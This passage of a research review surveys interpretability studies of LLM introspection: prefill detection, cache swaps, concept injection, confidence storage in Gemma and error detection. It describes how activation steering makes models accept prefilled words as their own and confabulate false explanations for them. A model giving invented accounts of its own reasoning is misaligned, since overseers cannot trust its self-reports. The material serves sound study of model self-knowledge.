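Lindsey used 50 pairs of a sentence and a random word. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each reply treated the word as an accident. He compared four conditions:

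| Concept vector | Where he adds it | Does the model disown the word less often? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nowhere | Baseline |
| The prefilled word | The sentence, before the prefill | Yes, in a certain range of layers |
| A different random word | The sentence, before the prefill | Not to the same extent |
| The prefilled word | The follow-up question, after the prefill | No similar effect |

In Claude Opus 4.1, the injection works best slightly past the middle of the network. It is ineffective about two-thirds of the way through, where the same model is best at noticing an injected concept, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

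Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest reductions, and many other Claude models showed smaller ones. For each model, Lindsey reports the largest reduction across all layers and injection strengths. The baseline is either no injection or injection of a different word, whichever had the lower rate of disowning. This baseline is strict, but taking the best of many settings inflates small effects, so the smaller reductions are less convincing. The models differ in training as well as capability, and Lindsey cautions that this makes it hard to say why their results differ.

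When the model accepts the word, it often makes up a reason why the word came to mind. In the "bread" example, it then backs away from its own bizarre explanation. Lindsey does not count such replies as disowning the word, which makes the effect look slightly larger. The invented reasons show that a model's claim about its intention can depend on its earlier activations even when the accompanying explanation is false.

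### A stored prediction or a fresh estimate

A model could decide whether a word was intentional in two basic ways. It could use the prediction it made before the word appeared, parts of which remain in the cache, or it could ignore that prediction and work out from the text what it would have said. Lindsey describes these as the ends of a spectrum, because a model can attend to any representation between the raw input and a nearly complete prediction.

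In an ordinary conversation, both methods would usually give the same result. If the sentence is about a painting on a wall, "bread" is equally unlikely in the cached prediction and when the model estimates it again. Lindsey's injection can distinguish the two methods because it changes the cached states but not the words.

The controls exclude several simpler explanations. A vector for a different word did not work as well, so the effect was not just that any disturbance made the model more willing to claim a word. Injecting "bread" only during the follow-up question did not work, so having the word active while answering was not enough. Lindsey also checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence, to make sure that the injection had not overwritten the text.

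These results are good evidence that the model uses cached states from before the prefill, but they don't show that it uses a cached prediction. The vector might instead make the model interpret the sentence as related to bread. A fresh estimate based on that interpretation would also rate "bread" as a reasonable reply. The copying test doesn't exclude this, because the model can copy words using information from early layers even if the vector has changed how later layers represent their meaning. Lindsey suggests that early-layer heads may do the copying.

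Lindsey prefers the stored-prediction explanation and names the QK circuit of concordance heads as a natural candidate for the comparison. The query would represent the word in the model's turn, and the key the word the model was going to say. He does not identify a head that does this, and the experiment could not have isolated one, because adding a vector to the residual stream affects all later heads that read the positions where it is added.

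A more decisive test would change only the state at the last position before the reply, where the model predicts the reply's first token. The model's verdict should change if it uses that prediction, but not if it re-estimates the word's likelihood from the sentence.

### Swapping the cache after the answer

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) change the cache of Llama 3.1 70B directly. They wrote eight pairs of prompts with equal numbers of tokens. Each pair has an open prompt, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and a specific one, which in this example begins "Describe haggis". On the open prompts, the chat-trained model's responses cover a much narrower range of topics than the base model's, which suggests that the topic is largely determined before the chat-trained model starts to write.

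The researchers instructed the model to answer and then report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. When they began the reply to the open food prompt with "Haggis is", the model usually reported the prefill. They then replaced the keys and values at the user's tokens with those from the "Describe haggis" prompt. In the five domains where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the model gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 before the swap. Afterward, the probability was below 0.01 in four domains and 0.16 in the fifth.

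The swap also works in the other direction. If the model chooses its own food and the researchers then insert the cache from the haggis prompt, the model can wrongly report a prefill. This happened in all eight domains for at least one of the swap times they tested.

The swap works even after the model has finished the answer and is about to assess it. The model therefore seems to make the comparison only when it needs to report on it. The swap changes the user's part of the cache but not the cached states at the answer's own tokens. If the model had marked "Haggis" as unexpected when it first processed the word, and later just read that mark, the swap would not have changed the verdict.

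G. and Lindsey interpret the cached states at the user's tokens as a stored intention, but the two prompts also contain different requests. After the swap, the cache represents a request to describe haggis. An answer about pizza doesn't fit that request, so a model that only compared its answer with the request would also report a prefill.

Lindsey's injection keeps the request fixed but may change how the model interprets it, while the cache swap uses natural activations but changes the request. Both are evidence that the verdict depends on states from earlier positions, but neither isolates a stored prediction of the reply, and neither G. nor Lindsey identifies the heads that make the comparison. Models can also use cues in the text itself. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that whether frontier models flag inserted text as foreign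 depends mainly on a mismatch in style.

### A separate signal of surprise

A model can respond to unexpected text without reporting that it is unexpected. G. and Lindsey found that each of five chat models predicted the next token with more confidence (lower output entropy) when reading its own answers than when reading another model's answers to the same questions. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed almost no difference.

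Part of the explanation is surprise, which measures how unlikely a token was according to the model's previous prediction. If the model gave the token a probability of $p$, its surprise is $S = -\ln p$. In the earlier example with four Australian cities, the unsure model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.5 and "Perth" 0.125, so their surprises are 0.69 and 2.08. The average surprise of a token sampled from this prediction equals the prediction's entropy, which is 1.21. "Canberra" is less surprising than this average, and "Perth" is more surprising.

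To measure how surprise affects the next prediction, the researchers added different tokens to the same context. With $H$ for the entropy before the added token and $\Delta H$ for the change after it, they found an approximately linear relationship:

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H} + \beta$$

The sensitivity $a$ was similar in the base model and the chat-trained model. The constant $\beta$ was near zero on web text but strongly negative in chats, so during a chat the model's entropy fell even after a token of exactly average surprise.

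A surprising token might also raise the entropy just because of its meaning, since an unusual word can allow more continuations. To address this, the researchers identified states in the residual stream that track surprise and pushed the activations towards them. Pushing towards high surprise raised the output entropy, and pushing towards low surprise lowered it. This supports the view that the model represents how well each token fits its expectations and uses this in its next prediction. The experiment doesn't show whether the model gets the surprise signal by reading the previous position's cached prediction. A head one position later could do this, but the researchers didn't identify one.

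The model does not seem to use this signal when asked about a prefill. G. and Lindsey measured how the cache swap changed the output of the attention layers, and split the change into two parts. The part along the directions for surprise and entropy had no effect on the verdict when they added it alone. The remaining part reproduced the full effect of the swap. A model can therefore use one mechanism to process a word as surprising and another to report whether it wrote that word.

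### Comparing two numbers in the text

A model can check written work by comparing one part of the text with another. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied this in four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. They wrote simple word problems with solutions such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", introduced errors into some of the solutions, and had each model complete a statement about whether the solution was valid.

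They used attribution patching to identify the connections that mattered, and found attention heads that compare digits in the two numbers. They call these consistency heads. One is head 12.2 in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a model that splits numbers into single digits. All the results lie between 10 and 19, so the first digits always match. The head also links the second digits, but only if they match. Other heads attend more strongly to digits that differ.

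A check of this kind finds an error only if the two numbers disagree:

| Calculation | Final answer | Do the numbers match? | Is the solution valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 8 = 13 | 13 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 + 8 = 16 | 13 | No | No |
| 5 + 8 = 13 | 16 | No | No |
| 5 + 8 = 16 | 16 | Yes | No |

The models often failed in the last case, as this explanation predicts. A prompt pair counts as correct only if the model accepts the valid solution and rejects the faulty one, so a model that accepts everything scores zero. Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B judged 99% of pairs correctly when only one number was wrong, but 3% when both numbers contained the same error. Phi-3-Mini fell from about 90% to 41%.

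Bertolazzi and colleagues ran Qwen-2.5-1.5B on solutions in which both numbers had the same error. They replaced the attention patterns of six consistency heads with patterns from solutions in which the numbers disagreed, and the model then rejected many more of the faulty solutions. They used six randomly chosen heads as a control. Because they also multiplied the inserted patterns by 3.1, the experiment shows that these heads can control the verdict but doesn't measure how much they contribute at their normal strength.

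All four models could complete the bare equation with 100% accuracy, but they compute the sum mostly in higher layers, while the consistency heads are in the lower and middle layers. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a linear probe could recover the correct result only from the higher layers. This fits the architectural limit on reading predictions, since a head in layer 12 cannot read what layer 22 computed, even at an earlier position.

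Bertolazzi and colleagues bypassed this limit by adding the layer 22 state at the first digit of the written result to the layer 1 state at the second digit. The model predicts the second digit from that layer 22 state, so in "5 + 8 = 16" the added state can supply the expected 3 at the position where the text has a 6. This improved accuracy by around 81% on solutions with the same error in both numbers, and did not markedly reduce accuracy on errors in the calculation alone.

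This extra connection lets the check use the model's own prediction. Without it, the consistency heads need only the two visible numbers. The researchers wrote all the solutions, so the model had made no earlier decision to write "16" that these heads could retrieve. The cached states these heads read need to encode only which digit is at each position.

### Checking the solution to a number puzzle

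A model can also check its own writing in this way. For *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. Given 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, the model tries several calculations and marks each failure "(not 28)". When it reaches 40 × 14 / 20 = 28, it writes "(this works)". Training made this format so regular that the researchers knew exactly where the model was about to give its verdict.

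Lee and colleagues recorded which heads gave at least 10% of their attention to the target number in the prompt when the model had just reached the right answer. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 met this threshold. They call these previous-token heads, but the heads attend to an earlier occurrence of the current number rather than to the token immediately before it.

The team also trained a probe to separate correct attempts from incorrect ones and found MLP neurons whose output weights point in the probe's directions. Some of these neurons promote words such as "success" or "correct", and others promote words such as "failed". Adding the probe's directions to the activations could make the model declare a wrong attempt successful or a right one unsuccessful. Switching off the success neurons made the model less certain, but it still usually accepted correct solutions.

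The researchers used the model's weights to estimate how strongly each head's output would activate the success neurons. They then removed the highest-scoring heads one at a time. Removing just three heads, 17.10, 17.11 and 17.14, almost completely stopped verification. In 300 puzzles that the model had originally solved, it now reached the solution, marked it as wrong and kept searching. The activity of most of the success neurons also fell to near zero or below. As a control, the researchers removed random sets of three heads.

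This is strong evidence that the trained model's verdict depends on these heads in this task. The heads may not be the whole mechanism, and Lee and colleagues do not claim they are. Other ways of scoring the heads produced different small groups whose ablation could also disable verification. Lee and colleagues also used zero ablation, so part of the effect could come from disturbing later components.

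Verification also seems to depend on just three heads partly because of the training. In the original Qwen2.5-3B, given five worked examples in its prompt, removing all 33 heads still disrupted verification almost completely, but removing the three had a weaker effect. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism.

They found a more distributed mechanism in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model. In this model, 552 of 1,920 heads met a lower attention threshold of 5%, and the smaller group that could disrupt verification still contained 351 heads. When verification was disrupted, the model often marked a correct solution as wrong but corrected itself shortly afterwards. The equation and the target were still in the text, so the model could check them again.

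In Countdown, both the calculated result and the target are in the text, so the heads do not need to infer anything about the model, such as why it tried a particular calculation or how confident it was. They could check a calculation written by a user in the same way. Many other tasks have no target in the prompt, and Lee and colleagues expect that checking an answer there requires the model's general knowledge. They suspect that similar internal states are involved, but their experiments do not test this.

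## How confidence in an answer is stored and retrieved

When a chatbot gives 80% as its confidence in an answer, that figure might come from the probability it assigned to the answer while writing it, from a separate judgement it stored along the way, or from a guess based on how obscure the question looks. Researchers have tested fairly directly whether models can report their own probabilities, and the results conflict.

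### Whether models can report their own probabilities

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) reported an early positive result from asking models about properties of their own hypothetical answers. For example, a model might have to continue a list of animals in one conversation and, in another, say what the second character of its continuation would be, without writing out any reasoning. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o answered 32.6% of such questions correctly, about as well as always guessing the most common property. Fine-tuning on examples of its own behaviour raised this to 49.4% on tasks left out of the training.

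To check whether the models had learned something that an outsider couldn't, the team also trained each model to predict another one. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did, as Llama's accuracy was only 36.6%.

One test checks whether a model's predictions about its own answers are calibrated. If a model names "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, the second character of its answer is "a" 70% of the time, so it should predict "a" with 70% probability. The training examples contained only the most likely answer, so they carried no information about these frequencies. Even so, on the animal task, training Llama on its own behaviour reduced the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. Training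 a model on another model's behaviour reduced the gap only to 21.3 points.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, working out in a single pass what they would answer and then computing the requested property of that answer. They did not test this mechanism. It would explain why the models failed on properties of long outputs, such as the sentiment of a movie review they would write, since a single pass can hardly simulate a long output. In some cases, models did not predict their own behavior better than other models did. For example, GPT-4o predicted whether Llama would give in when asked "Are you sure?" slightly better than Llama itself did (76.5% against 74.5%).

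Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters and gave them no extra training. In one experiment, a model sees the beginning $C$ of a text and two candidate next words. The researchers measure its preference directly from its probabilities:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \ln P(w_1 \mid C) - \ln P(w_2 \mid C)$$

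They then ask the model which word is the better continuation, 1 or 2, and compute the same difference in log probability for the two replies. If the words have probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02, the direct difference is 1.39. If the replies "1" and "2" have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the stated difference is 0.41. If the model uses its own word probabilities to answer, the stated difference should tend to be larger when the direct difference is larger, though the two don't have to be equal.

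A model's stated preferences could correlate with its own probabilities because both reflect ordinary knowledge of English. Song and colleagues therefore tested whether the preferences match the model's own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model, such as a copy trained from a different random starting point. On grammatical and ungrammatical sentence pairs, a model's own probabilities were not a significantly better match than a close relative's, and only those of unrelated models were slightly worse. Even within one model, the correlation never exceeded 0.25, or about 6% of the variance. The word-prediction test gave the same negative result on encyclopedia text, news, nonsense sentences and random word sequences.

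Confusing prompts are unlikely to explain the failure, because the models answered the grammar questions well above chance. Reporting a whole sentence's probability would be hard, since the model would have to add up log-probabilities from many positions. The word-prediction task requires much less computation, because the model's prediction after $C$ is already partly formed in the cache, where later heads could read it. The models still showed no sign of privileged access on this task.

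Song and colleagues point out that Binder's team trained their models for the task and did not control for how similar the compared models were. If Llama and GPT-4o tend to give different answers, each will be better at reproducing its own. In the Binder study, the outside model's accuracy stopped improving after about 10,000 training examples, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it. The two studies also measured different abilities, and a model might learn to predict its most likely answer without being able to report how strongly it prefers one word to another. Song's team acknowledge that larger or closed models might do better.

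### Where Gemma stores its confidence

Rating an answer is a different task from reporting a probability, and a model could rate answers well without access to its output distribution. Kumaran and colleagues studied what happens inside the 62-layer model Gemma 3 27B when it rates its own answers to trivia questions. The prompt shows the question and the answer, then a line break, then instructions to choose one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Each class begins with a different token, so the model's prediction at the last position of the prompt determines the rating. The model answered 77.4% of the questions correctly, and its ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones moderately well.

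The model could compute its confidence at the last position, after processing the request for a rating, or compute it as soon as the answer is complete and retrieve it later. Attention heads at the line break after the answer cannot attend to the instructions that follow, so any confidence stored there must have been computed before the model reached the request.

To look for such a state, the researchers averaged the activations from 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain", subtracted the average from 25 that it had rated "No chance", and used the difference as a steering vector. All 50 answers were correct, so the vector should represent confidence rather than correctness. Adding the vector at the line break raised the stated confidence and subtracting it lowered it, most strongly in layers 21–25. At the last position, steering worked best in layers 30–35. Steering had no effect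 at the token right after the line break. It also worked at the last token of the answer, but that result is harder to interpret because the token is part of the answer.

In the patching experiment, the researchers took answers with high ratings and replaced the embeddings of the answer tokens with averages from other trials. The rating fell to the lowest class, and its first token changed every time. They then restored the original state at one position in one layer. Restoring the state at the line break in layer 25 brought back 24.3% of the lost confidence, compared with −1.4% for the token after it. Replacing the state at the line break with an average while leaving the answer intact partly disrupted the ratings.

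The line break probably holds a judgement of the answer rather than a copy that later layers evaluate. Patching alone would not distinguish the two, but swapping states between high- and low-confidence answers provides evidence for a judgement. A copied answer would normally not fit the new question, so it should have lowered the rating in both directions, but high-confidence states raised it. The effect peaked at layer 26, and the researchers had matched the trials for the length of the question and answer.

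Interventions like these can give misleading results if they push a model into states that never occur naturally. Kumaran and colleagues found that the changes they made at the line break were about as large as those at the next token, where the same interventions had no effect on the ratings. A general disturbance should have affected the ratings from both positions.

### From the answer to the stated rating

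To trace how confidence moves through the model, the researchers blocked attention connections in 12 consecutive layers at a time, using a shortened prompt that asks for a single digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the line break from attending to the answer had the largest effect when the blocked range was centred on layers 22–28. Blocking the last position from attending to the line break had the largest effect around layers 30–36. This order is consistent with the line break gathering information from the answer and the last position retrieving it several layers later.

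The table shows how often the first token of the rating changed. The long prompt is the one with ten verbal classes.

| Prompt | Blocked connection | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Short | From the line break to the answer | About 20% |
| Short | From the last position to the line break | About 21% |
| Short | From the last position to the token after the line break (control) | About 10% |
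| Long | From the last position to the line break | No effect |
| Long | From all later positions to the line break | 20% |
| Long | From all later positions to the last answer token | 50% |
| Long | The same, but the line break keeps its access | 20% |
| Long | From all later positions to the whole answer | 70% |
| Long | The same, but the line break keeps its access | 40% |

The results for the long prompt support the explanation that the tokens in between relay the information when the direct connection is unavailable. Ratings change when every later token is blocked from attending to the line break, and letting only the line break attend to the answer prevents many of the changes that would otherwise occur.

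The line break is not the only source. When it keeps its access to the answer but all other later positions lose theirs, 40% of the ratings still change. With the short prompt, the share of ratings that change is only about 11 percentage points higher when retrieval is blocked than in the control. That difference probably understates how much the model relies on the line break, because each block covers only 12 of the 62 layers and a rating can weaken without its first token changing. Kumaran and colleagues call retrieval from the cache the dominant mechanism but not the only one. The blocking results are stronger evidence that the model uses this route than that the route is dominant.

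Results were broadly similar with Qwen 2.5 7B and with mathematics and multiple-choice questions, although on multiple choice only swaps towards higher confidence showed an effect, and it was not significant. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model that writes out its thoughts before answering, restoring or swapping the state at the line break still affected the rating, but replacing it with an average did not. Information about confidence built up during the written reasoning and was strongest at its end, so the last position may have been able to read it there rather than at the line break.

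### What the stored state contains

A stored confidence could still be just a copy of the answer's probability. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues recorded the log-probability (negative surprise) of every token when Gemma first generated its answers. They summarised each answer with six measures: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance over its tokens, and the values for its first and last tokens. A regression on all six explained 10.0% of the variance in stated confidence, and the minimum alone explained about as much.

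They then added the activations at the line break to the regression and measured the improvement:

$$R^2_{\text{unique}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{log-probabilities}}$$

At layer 40, the activations explained a further 38.0% of the variance. For comparison, when Gemma rated the same answers in two runs, one set of ratings explained 40% of the variance in the other. Much of the variation in stated confidence is therefore consistent across runs, and the log-probabilities account for little of it.

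The comparison somewhat favours the activations. They provide 5,376 numbers per answer, while the log-probabilities provide six. The activations may also encode the topic or type of question, which a regression could use to partly predict the rating. The six log-probability measures record how likely the chosen tokens were, but not how close the runner-up was or how widely the remaining probability was spread. The result therefore shows that stated confidence isn't a simple readout of the answer's log-probability, but it could still be some other function of the output distribution.

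A further experiment intervened at the colon just before the answer. The model predicts the answer's first token there, so the colon's final state determines the whole distribution for that token. Steering, patching and averaging at the colon affected the stated confidence no more than at the control position, although the same interventions did change it at the line break. A regression at the colon explained about 20% of the variance in confidence, compared with roughly 75% at the line break. (These regressions used different settings from those behind the 38.0% figure, so the results aren't comparable with it.) The colon therefore holds some information about confidence, but the model evidently makes little use of it when stating its confidence.

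This is good evidence that the rating doesn't depend on a cached copy of the first-token prediction. It doesn't show the same for the predictions of later answer tokens, which form at other positions. Together with the regression, this result suggests that the model evaluates how well the completed answer fits the question and stores the result of that evaluation. Such an evaluation can use information that wasn't available when the model generated the first token, including the rest of the answer.

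Whether this counts as self-referential depends on the step. The model first evaluates the answer as text. In these experiments the answer is part of the prompt, and the state at the line break would be the same if a user had typed the same words. The last position later retrieves that state to produce a rating, and this step does use an internal state as information about the model's own judgement. The stored judgement concerns the answer's quality rather than its probability, which would explain how a model could state its confidence usefully and still fail Song's tests.

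### Detecting and correcting errors

If the model stores an evaluation of its answer at the line break, it might also use that evaluation to notice mistakes. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 3 27B on 7,227 trivia questions. The model answered each question, stated its confidence, judged in a separate step whether the answer was correct, and then answered again. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% on the second attempt. When judging its first answers, the model accepted 98% of the correct ones but also 68% of the wrong ones.

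The researchers borrow two terms from neuroscience. First-order confidence comes directly from the generation probabilities, and second-order confidence comes from a partly independent evaluation. They argue that a first-order system that always chooses the most probable token can't detect its own errors, because the chosen answer has the highest probability by definition. This argument seems too strong. A model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.4 and divides the rest among other cities will choose "Canberra", but it could still use the 0.4 to flag the answer as more likely wrong than right.

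Their more convincing evidence comes from measuring how well different signals predict whether the model accepts or rejects an answer. They used the AUROC, which is the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen accepted answer above a randomly chosen rejected one, so chance is 0.5. Among wrong answers, the log-probability scored 0.481, so it didn't predict which errors the model would catch. Stated confidence scored 0.737, and a probe on the state at the line break scored 0.958. At that position, the model had not yet read the request to check its answer, so the state already contains most of the information that determines the verdict.

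The state also holds some information about which errors the model can fix. The model changed a wrong first answer in 856 cases, and about a third of the new answers were correct. Stated confidence hardly predicted which ones (0.524), and a combination of the model's outputs did no better than chance. The probe reached 0.614, meaning that it would correctly rank a successful correction against a failed one about 61% of the time. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model internally represents whether it has the knowledge to correct itself, but this result is weak evidence for that claim.

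The corresponding score was higher in Qwen 2.5 7B (0.774) and when the researchers gave Gemma wrong answers it had not produced (0.813 to 0.858). With these supplied answers, Gemma can often succeed by giving the answer it would have given anyway, so the probe may partly detect whether Gemma knows the answer. For Gemma's own answers, the state at the line break still improved the prediction after the researchers controlled for a separate estimate of whether Gemma knew the answer.

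Gemma was better at rejecting planted wrong answers than its own, even when the planted ones were plausible, and it was best at rejecting those unrelated to the question. Judging how well an answer fits the question would produce this pattern without self-reference, because the model would need no record of having written the answer. It would also explain why the model's own errors are the hardest for it to catch, since the knowledge that led to a wrong answer may also make that answer look right.

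To test whether the model uses the stored state, the researchers again replaced the answer tokens with averages. They measured error detection with $d'$, which compares how often the model accepts correct and incorrect answers and is zero if it accepts both equally often. The replacement lowered $d'$ from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the line break at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering 74% of the drop.

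However, averaging out the line break alone made almost no difference, apparently because the last answer token carries the same information. At layer 27, $d'$ was 0.82 when the researchers averaged out only the last answer token and 0.31 when they averaged out both positions. The state at the line break is therefore enough to restore most of the error detection, but it isn't necessary. This kind of redundancy complicates many ablation experiments.

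### Looking for the heads involved

These experiments test positions and layers rather than individual attention heads, so they don't identify which heads carry confidence. Kumaran and colleagues leave finding those heads to future work.

Some attention heads behave differently when a model makes a mistake. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, asked Llama 3.1 8B what King Henry is holding in a portrait of Henry VIII. The right answer is gloves and a dagger, but the model wrote "falcon". One head in layer 29 attended strongly to the preceding token throughout the answer, except at "falcon", where its attention dropped sharply. The team found similar heads, which they call uncertainty-aware heads, in all the models they tested.

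Their detection method needs no examples labelled as right or wrong. In each of the middle layers, it selects the head that attends most to the preceding token on average over the answer. It then computes a confidence score $c_i$ for each token $i$ after the first:

$$c_i = \alpha\, p_i + (1 - \alpha)\, a_{i,i-1}\, c_{i-1}$$

Here $p_i$ is the token's probability, $a_{i,i-1}$ is the head's attention to the preceding token, and $\alpha$ sets how much the probability counts. The last term passes on doubt about earlier tokens. With $\alpha = 0.2$, $p_i = 0.6$ and $c_{i-1} = 0.7$, an attention weight of 0.5 gives a score of 0.40, while a weight of 0.1 gives 0.18. The method averages the negative logarithms of these scores over the answer in each layer and takes the highest average as the uncertainty.

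Across twelve datasets covering question answering, summarisation and translation, the method usually ranked best or second-best on average on each task, and it added less than 1% to the running time. The results are much weaker as evidence about what the heads do. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, a simpler score based only on the selected heads' attention reached 0.144 on the team's main measure of detection quality, compared with 0.413 for the full method, which also uses token probabilities. Replacing the attention weights with a gradient-based measure of importance lowered performance by only 0.4% on average. For chat-trained models, the team set $\alpha$ to 0.9, which leaves little weight for attention.

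Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest that a model relies less on the immediate context when it makes something up, so the drop in attention could be a symptom of uncertainty rather than a way of carrying it. Alternatively, these heads could be reading the partial prediction of the current token that the cache holds at the preceding position. The team did not change the heads' attention to see whether the model's behaviour followed, and they did not ask the models how confident they were. An outside program can use these heads to detect errors, but nothing so far shows that the model uses them to judge itself. (The "uncertainty quantification heads" in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025) are something else: extra modules that researchers train and attach to a model.)

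To find the heads that retrieve Gemma's stored confidence, researchers could use the short prompt and block attention from the last position to the line break. They could do this in one head at a time around layers 30–36, then in small groups of heads. If a head carries the confidence, blocking it should also weaken the effect of steering at the line break. Blocking a head whose attention merely changes when confidence is low would not weaken that effect.

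## How models notice a change made to their activations

Kumaran and colleagues had to locate Gemma's stored confidence before they could test whether the model used it. With concept injection, the method behind Lindsey's "bread" experiment, researchers skip this step because they create the internal state themselves. They can then ask the model whether it notices anything.

### How researchers inject a concept

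Most studies make a concept vector in much the same way as Lindsey made the one for "bread". Let $x^l(c)$ be the residual stream after layer $l$ at the end of the prompt "Tell me about $c$", and let $B$ be a set of other words. The concept vector is

$$v_c = x^l(c) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} x^l(b)$$

To inject the concept, the software adds a multiple of this vector to the stream at the same layer, at every position $t$ in a chosen range:

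$$x_t^l \leftarrow x_t^l + \alpha\, v_c$$

In the main test, Lindsey tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asks whether the model detects one and, if so, what it is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues throughout the reply.

The strength $\alpha$ has to fall within a fairly narrow range. The model reports nothing if it is too low, and the concept takes over the reply if it is too high. For example, a strong "vegetables" vector made Claude Opus 4.1 answer that fruits and vegetables are good for it. Opus 4.1 did best at strengths of 2 and 4, with the injection about two-thirds of the way through the network. Even at workable strengths, an injection can influence the reply without the model reporting it, as when the model denied detecting an injected "ocean" vector but added that the ocean remained calm.

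### Detecting a change and naming it

Naming the injected concept (identification) is less impressive than noticing that something was injected (detection). Injecting a vector for "bread" makes a model more likely to say "bread", so the model could name the concept without registering anything about its own state. It is less obvious why the vector would make the model answer "yes" when asked whether something was injected, since bread has nothing to do with injection.

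Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, named the concept correctly, and gave a coherent reply. In one failed trial, the model denied any injection, used the word "amphitheaters" out of place, and only then reported the thought, so it could have inferred the injection from its own strange sentence.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly identified an injected thought in about 20% of trials. This figure isn't directly comparable with the detection rates in most other studies because it also requires identification. None of the production models that Lindsey tested reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection.

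A model might also report detecting a thought only because doing so lets it talk about the concept. To check this, Lindsey changed the prompt so that a model that detected nothing could talk about any concept. Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. He also injected random vectors, which worked much less well. The model reported an injection in 9 of 100 trials, all with vectors as large as a concept vector at strength 8. But reversed concept vectors were about as effective as the originals, even though the words the model named had no clear pattern.

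### A general shift towards "yes"

An injection could make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025). They injected a concept while the model processed one sentence, asked whether it had detected an injected thought there, and measured the logit of "YES" minus the logit of "NO". This difference was −3.96 without an injection, and one of the strongest injections raised it by 3.19. But the same injection raised it by 3.22 on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two increases differed by an average of only 0.01.

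The apparent detection in this model therefore comes entirely from a shift that affects unrelated questions just as much. Even with the increase of 3.19, the average difference would be −0.77, so the model would still favour "NO". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) gives the same explanation for yes-or-no detection in small models.

A uniform shift carries no information about where an injection happened, though. When Hahami and colleagues asked which of ten sentences had received the injection, Llama was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It also picked which of two sentences had received the stronger injection with up to 83% accuracy. Both results held only for injections in early layers. The model can therefore use information about the change, even though its yes-or-no answers give no evidence of this.

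In larger models, a uniform shift toward "yes" seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. Lindsey injected concepts while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. This control is weaker if the model is much surer of those answers than of its answer about whether it notices an injection. If an injection raised the logit of "yes" relative to "no" by 4 on every question, a question that started at −3 would move to 1, and the probability of "yes" would rise from 5% to 73%. A question that started at −10 would move to −6, and the probability would stay below 1%.

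*Latent Introspection* reports results that partly fit this concern. Injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers, but by up to 25.8 points on questions the model often got wrong. The largest change on questions about the injection was 39.1 points, although in several conditions the probability changed more on the questions the model often got wrong.

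*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used controls that resemble the real question more closely, testing Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say so about itself, which suggests that the prompt's wording biased its answers. At layers where this bias was low, Qwen still accepted some absurd claims. With one setting, it reported feeling that it had hands in 29% of trials and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. It reported its own injection more often than it accepted any of these claims.

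Lederman and Mahowald also applied the logit lens to trials in which the model wrongly denied an injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection. Injection lowered this ratio on simple questions whose answer is "no". This drop is better evidence against a uniform shift than a count of changed answers, because the ratio can reveal effects too small to change the reply. Some of the large models' "yes" answers still come from the prompt-specific bias, so a raw detection rate overstates how well they detect injections.

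### More than one direction

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62, with a strength of 4. The model detected 38.2% of the injections on average and gave no false alarms. The detection rate ranged from 100% for "garlic" to zero for "silk" and "irony". Gemma generally did better with concrete, distinctive things, whereas Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice".

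The variation between concepts could mean that some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that promotes "yes". Macar and colleagues divided the concepts into those that Gemma detected in at least 32% of trials and those it detected less often. They subtracted the average vector of one group from that of the other to get a mean-difference direction $d$, scaled to length 1. They could then split each concept vector into a part along $d$ and a remainder:

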